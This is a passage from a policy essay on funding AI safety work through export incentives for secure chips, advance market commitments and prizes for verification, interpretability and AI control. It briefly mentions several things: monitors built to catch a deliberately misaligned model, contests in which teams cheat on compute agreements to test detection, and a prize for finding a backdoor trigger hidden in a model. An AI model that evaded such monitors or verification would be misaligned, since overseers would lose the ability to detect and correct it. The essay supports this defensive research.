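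Burga replies that a location check narrows a chip's position only to an area tens to hundreds of miles wide and sends no private data. CNAS says it does not advocate a remote off switch, and that issuing operating licences could require several governments and companies to agree. Buyers could still fear that the chip does more than its maker admits, or that someone abroad will refuse to renew its licence. This distrust would hurt the January 2024 proposal most, because part of its reward was access to Chinese customers. Burga's plan does not depend on China, but buyers in India or Indonesia might have similar worries.

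### Export policy since 2025

The rule that Burga wanted to amend lasted about four months. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. A manufacturer that had begun work on a secure chip to keep the 1,700-chip allowance would have lost its reward long before the chip was ready.

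According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), President Trump agreed after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. In January 2026 the government began to review applications case by case, subject to security conditions. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Nvidia had been selling the H200 elsewhere since 2024, so this access did not reward a new, more secure design.

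Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. In November it said it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but did not explain why. Those sales were worth as much as a year of full extra allowances for 64 importers under Burga's plan. Access to China could therefore be a far larger reward than anything he offers, but it has also been unpredictable.

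Controls on other countries tightened the same month. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. All but Brazil are on Burga's list of less trusted destinations. The rule exempts many sales in the five added countries if the buyer is headquartered in the United States, so the exemption depends on the customer rather than the chip. BIS could revive Burga's idea by using the same rule to offer easier licences for certified chips.

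The rule took effect three days after BIS filed it on 16 November, whereas CNAS expected the harder security features to take at least 18 months. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so BIS might certify a chip in good faith and still have little control over the policy that makes the certificate valuable.

The rule also requires licences for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, even if the chips are somewhere else. A location check cannot detect this remote use, because the chip never leaves its approved country. Detecting it would take other measures, such as secure records of how much computation each customer uses, or checks on the customers.

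Congress, meanwhile, is considering a mandate, the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 and would require exported AI chips to have safeguards against smuggling. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could choose among several methods, including location checks and periodic inspections. Rehman argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, since owners could otherwise prepare for them. CNAS describes a case in which a smuggler installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

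The bill limits Commerce to "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", so it would spread existing technology without rewarding the development of anything new. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions that the company could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The government has to set terms for firms that know much more than it does about what the work involves, just as vaccine makers know more than it does about their production costs.

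On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed a set of bills restricting chip sales to China, which committee members wanted in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The Chip Security Act was among the measures under negotiation for the defence bill but had not become law.

Nvidia has begun to adopt location checks without being promised export access. By December 2025 it had built optional software that could estimate which country a chip was in from how long the chip took to reply. In written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's co-founder told the Senate committee that the company had deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone. Smugglers have little reason to install optional software, so a legal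 requirement could still make a large difference.

Burga thinks it is reasonable to require location checks, which need little new research, but warns that mandating less mature features could force firms to adopt technology that is not yet commercially viable. If Congress requires location checks, firms could no longer earn extra export access by adding them. Export access would then be mainly useful for rewarding harder features, such as tamper-resistant hardware. These features take the longest to develop, so they depend most on a lasting promise of access.

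## Paying for AI safety results

Export access can reward only firms that sell chips abroad. Auditors, software developers and makers of data-centre equipment would want money instead. The founders of AI companies may be a large new source of funding. The seven co-founders of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's valuation in February 2026, those pledges were worth about $37.8 billion. The pledges are not legally binding, and only part of the money would go to AI safety.

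### Why pull funding appeals to donors

Few people are ready to distribute money on that scale. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving, the largest charitable funder of AI safety, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do serious AI safety grantmaking. In 2025 the three grant investigators on his organisation's technical safety team handled more than $140 million. Advocates of pull funding argue that grantmaking cannot grow fast enough because each grant takes an expert's time. A funder who offers a set price for a result can let anyone try to deliver it.

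The shortage is easy to exaggerate. At about $47 million per investigator, granting another $1 billion a year would take about 21 more investigators, and by Hazell's account his team tripled in a year without lowering the average value of its grants. Pull funding also needs staff. Frontier is a group of companies that promised in 2022 to buy $925 million of carbon removal. *How to start an advance market commitment* (2024), a Works in Progress guide by Nan Ransohoff, who helped launch Frontier, reports that it had about 16 employees and signed main purchase contracts worth $157 million in 2023, or roughly $10 million per employee. The comparison is unfair to Frontier because it counts all of Frontier's staff but only Coefficient Giving's investigators. Even so, it gives little reason to expect that an AMC would save much labour.

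Funders could also make grantmaking itself quicker. According to *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applicants now have to diagnose a problem, design a project and nominate themselves to run it, and grantmakers have to judge all three at once. If specialists diagnosed the problems and designed the projects first, grantmakers would only have to decide who could carry them out.

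A better argument for pull funding is that researchers know their own prospects better than funders do. Oscar Delaney makes this point in his July 2026 essay *AI safety prizes*, and adds that a donor who pays later can keep the money invested, which might more than double what it buys. One reader replied that contestants also take investment returns into account. If everyone can double their money in a year, a team values £2 million next year no more than £1 million today. Waiting therefore helps only if the donor expects better returns than the contestants do, which may be true of donors who hold shares in AI companies.

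### Proposals from 2026

One proposal follows the vaccine AMC closely. Donors would publish a specification for a product, and when an AI company bought something that met it, they would top up the price to a fixed total. The suggested products are third-party audits, secure computing clusters and tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. The proposal doesn't set the specifications, the prices or the size of the fund. Audits would be awkward to fund this way, because the AI company chooses the auditor and may prefer one that is unlikely to find fault, in which case the donors' money would reward lenient audits.

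The same proposal also calls for a safety prize of at least $100 million, citing the Ansari XPRIZE, which offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft. Twenty-six teams together spent more than $100 million trying to win it. Advocates count this as a tenfold return on the prize money, but the total includes what 25 teams spent on vehicles that did not win. All the teams could also hope for fame or a future business in spaceflight. Teams working on a safety tool that nobody plans to buy would have less reason to spend a combined ten times the prize.

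Another plan, written for an essay contest about how the OpenAI Foundation should spend its money, would start much more slowly, spending a few million dollars on deciding what to buy before committing billions. Open contests would collect ideas, and experts would value them, perhaps by dividing play money among them. Lawyers and economists would then work out which outcomes a contract could cover. The plan cites the vaccine AMC as its precedent and gives a design cost of $1–2 million, or about 0.1% of the eventual fund, but that figure is only a guess from an AI model.

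Delaney ranks fields of AI safety by how well a prize would suit them. Compute verification, or checking what AI chips are doing without exposing private data, comes first because engineers can describe in detail what they need. Delaney suggests an AMC for a set number of devices that would restrict existing data centres to running finished models (inference) rather than training new ones, or alternatively a prize for a working prototype. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, falls in the middle. Delaney is pessimistic about specifying a solution to alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend, and thinks policy research is a poor fit because judging it is so subjective.

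### What the Institute for Progress recommends

IFP, where Burga developed his export plan, also wants to speed up verification, but mostly by other means. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that companies or countries will agree to limit dangerous AI research only if they can check on one another. They estimate that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on verification technology. They propose a consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. It would award grants, give researchers access to AI hardware, run prizes and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Two government research funders, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation, would run their own programmes.

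Philanthropists would fund the prizes, which come in two forms. Simple prizes would pay whoever solved a well-defined problem, with no money or hardware in advance. One such problem is telling from a data centre's power use and temperature whether it is training a model, even when the operator tries to disguise the work. Another is speeding up zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a claim without revealing the data behind it. An earlier industry-funded contest, ZPrize, paid out more than $4 million for faster proofs and produced average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times.

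The more ambitious form is a "grand challenge." A few selected teams would each receive a research budget and full access to a small computing cluster. They would sign mock agreements, such as a promise to run models but not train them, and then try to cheat. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. Fist and colleagues admit that no contestants could match the skill of a hostile state's intelligence service, but the contest would expose weaknesses that the designers might miss.

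None of these measures is an AMC, because none commits a funder to pay for each verification device that data centres adopt. An earlier IFP essay, Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, also relies on push funding. It proposes a publicly backed programme of about $30 million over three years, in which researchers would build a prototype with a tamper-proof enclosure and an extra processor that checks claims about how the chip is used. Industry would then develop the design into a product.

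In 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended advance market commitments for interpretability tools. It first suggested them when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, and gave its reasons in a later submission, *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025). Defence and intelligence agencies would describe what they wanted to be able to learn about a model, and the government would promise to buy tools that met the description. IFP wanted many groups to compete because researchers disagree about which methods will work. The government would pay nothing unless a group succeeded.

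Disagreement about methods is a good reason to use pull funding, but only if the buyer knows what result it wants. Delaney warns that interpretability may change direction so quickly that a prize for a particular approach could be largely irrelevant within a year. Agencies could avoid this by specifying what a tool must find instead of how it must work. For example, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding the trigger they had hidden in a model. But a tool that finds one planted trigger might miss flaws that nobody planted, which agencies would most want to find.

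### When to use a prize instead

Ransohoff's guide comes from progress studies, a movement that studies how to speed up useful innovation, and gives three conditions for using an AMC. Inventors must be holding back because they doubt that anyone will pay enough. The funder must be able to describe the product but not know who can best make it. The product must still need support after someone invents it, until ordinary buyers can take over. If the product needs support only until it is invented, Works in Progress recommends a prize or a patent as simpler. If the funder already knows who should build the product, it can sign a contract with that supplier.

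By these criteria, software usually suits a prize. ZPrize published every entry as open-source code, so anyone could copy the winning methods at almost no cost. But a factory has to make each verification device, and a prize for the first working one would not pay for the rest.

A prize can offer prestige as well as money, and it can attract people unknown to funders. When Delaney posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum as OscarD (2026), one reader, Austin, was keen on ambitious versions, "AMCs especially", but thought that advocates overrate a large sum of prize money and that seeking out entrants and giving them quick feedback matters more. That advice probably applies less to an AMC, because a hardware firm has to recover the cost of its factory, whereas a well-run essay contest can attract good writers with a small reward.

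### Specifying and checking the result

Delaney warns that if a large prize has badly chosen conditions, people will meet them without solving the problem. For alignment, a varied panel of researchers might instead award billions of dollars once they agreed, with high confidence, that someone had solved it. Delaney doubts that a single prize is the best design, because progress will probably come in many small steps. Firms and their investors would also have to guess what the panel would accept. XPRIZE, the foundation behind the spaceflight prize, angered contestants in a later competition when its judges withheld the grand prize from teams that had passed the objective tests.

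Control research offers a more objective test. Contestants could use a weak model to build a monitor that catches a stronger, deliberately misaligned model with a minimum reliability, within a fixed computing budget. But a test this clear may make a large reward unnecessary, since AI systems can already do some of this research. Fist and colleagues describe an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. A donor who fixes a price today could pay millions for work that an AI system will soon do in a week. The contest essayist replied that AI does best when it can measure its progress along the way, and that prizes should target problems where only the end result is clear. The range of such problems is probably shrinking. An AMC for hardware carries less risk of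 overpaying, because even if AI does the design work, someone still has to manufacture and install the devices.

Verification is easier to specify than alignment, but some of its goals are still out of reach. A device might show that a data centre is running models and not training them, but Fist and colleagues doubt that anything could verify a rule allowing only training that makes a model better aligned. Even the easier goal needs a test in which someone tries to hide the training. Early evidence suggests that power use reveals training when nobody is hiding it, so a test without concealment would reward devices that fail when an operator cheats.

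Checking also has to continue after the sale. The vaccine contract's standard could never become stricter, but attackers keep finding new ways into security products, so a device that passes this year may be useless next year. Donors could pay part of each top-up on delivery and the rest after the device had withstood a year of attacks by people paid to break it. That would keep the standard fixed while making firms responsible for repairing weaknesses, though firms would wait longer for their money.

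### Finding lasting buyers

Frontier is the best evidence of what happens when an AMC starts without an established market. Its buyers wanted methods that could eventually remove carbon dioxide for less than $100 a ton, but the companies they found were small and expensive. Frontier therefore pays for early tons from firms whose methods might become cheap later. An economist who advised on the design asked whether this was an AMC at all, since Frontier was not buying the finished product.

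By October 2026, Frontier had contracted for 1,835,427 tons of carbon removal at a total of $679 million, or about $370 a ton, according to its *Progress* page. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons (5%), more than two-thirds of it since November 2025. In a survey of companies that had recently won early contracts, 71% of founders told Frontier that its launch had played a part in their decision to start a company. Founders who had won contracts had an obvious reason to credit Frontier, and other buyers and governments were also entering the market. Still, the number of carbon removal companies has grown from about a dozen in 2022 to hundreds. Frontier provides better evidence than the vaccine AMC that promised purchases can draw firms into a new field.

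It is much less clear who will pay when the fund runs out. Ransohoff called this the risk of "a bridge to nowhere". Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) raised the group's total commitment to $1.8 billion but still described future demand as the major question. Each new deal now has to show how regulation, government purchases or another lasting source of demand could take over.

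Verification devices would face the same problem sooner. Suppose, with invented figures, that donors pledge $150 million for a device that shows whether a data centre is training models. Data centres need 100,000 a year. A firm that commits to supplying 20,000 a year earns a fifth of the fund, or $30 million. The fund pays the firm $1,000 for each of its first 30,000 units, on top of the $500 the data centre pays. After that, the firm must keep selling at $500. Each device costs $400 to make, and the firm must spend $25 million on development and tooling before it sells any. The table shows its position after a five-year contract, ignoring interest.

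| Devices bought from the firm each year | Top-ups received | Earnings from the $500 price, after production costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $30 million | $10 million | $15 million profit |
| 10,000 | $30 million | $5 million | $10 million profit |
| 4,000 | $20 million | $2 million | $3 million loss |
| None | $0 | $0 | $25 million loss |

The firm can cope with half the demand it planned for, but not with none. A data centre gains little by proving to outsiders that it is not training a model, so it will pay $500 only if a law, a customer or an international agreement gives it a reason. If no such reason appears, nobody buys a device and the donors keep their $150 million, so a firm that expects this outcome will not invest. If demand would be full with a rule and zero without one, the firm can expect to break even only if it thinks the chance of a rule is at least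 62.5%.

Ammann and Dalrymple see a wider market that includes cloud customers who want to know that nobody has tampered with their work, and developers who want to prove claims about their models without revealing secrets. But these buyers may accept much weaker protections than a suspicious government would demand. Fist and colleagues want public agencies to fund much of the work on verification because, they write, it "has no clear commercialization potential".

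Demand for the devices also depends on an agreement, but Fist and colleagues argue from the history of nuclear arms control that governments often need a way to verify an agreement before they will sign it. The devices may therefore have to exist before there is demand for them. Donors could solve this by buying a stock of devices outright and keeping it ready, though they would give up the protection of the market test. In the example, 30,000 devices at the full $1,500 each would cost $45 million.

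The US government accepted a similar risk in Operation Warp Speed, its 2020 programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. It guaranteed orders for 900 million doses, even if the pandemic ended before some of the vaccines were ready. Ransohoff counts this as an AMC, but the government signed separate contracts with individual firms, so most of the promises were closer to advance purchase agreements.

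### Financing the work

Operation Warp Speed combined purchase promises with direct support. The government agreed to pay Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses if it produced a working vaccine, but it also funded other companies' research and helped with distribution. Some of the key technology, including the fatty particles that carry the vaccine into cells, came from decades of publicly funded science, and demand for a vaccine was enormous in any case. The programme is good evidence for combining push and pull funding in an emergency, but we can't tell from it what the purchase promises would have achieved by themselves.

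AI safety teams are usually much poorer than drug companies. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Fist and colleagues estimate that an ideal cluster for testing verification might cost tens of millions. Supporters of large prizes argue that investors would fund promising teams in return for a share of the winnings. Investors might do so if a team was likely to be paid, but they would want a much larger prize if payment depended on a law that might never pass.

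Suppose investors in the device firm put the chance of a rule at 25%. To cover $25 million of costs on average, the firm would need to earn $100 million if the rule were adopted. Its top-ups would have to rise from $30 million to $90 million, and the donors' whole fund from $150 million to $450 million. Donors could instead pay $20 million of the firm's costs in advance and offer only $10 million in top-ups. Both arrangements cost donors $22.5 million per firm on average. If no rule is adopted, however, donors lose nothing and the firm loses $25 million with top-ups alone, while donors lose $20 million and the firm loses $5 million with the advance payment. A small firm that could not survive a $25 million loss would demand more than $90 million in top-ups to take the risk, so the mixed arrangement would be cheaper for donors.

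Frontier mixes the two. It typically pays young companies $500,000 in advance for a small amount of carbon removal, and signs larger contracts, payable on delivery, with companies that look ready to grow. Banks are more willing to lend to companies that hold these larger contracts. NULIFE, a Canadian firm that turns biological waste into oil and stores it underground, won an advance purchase in 2024. After delivering more than half of that order, it secured a $44.2 million contract to remove 122,000 tons by 2030 (Frontier, 2025). A verification start-up could likewise receive a grant for its prototype and an AMC for the devices it later sells.
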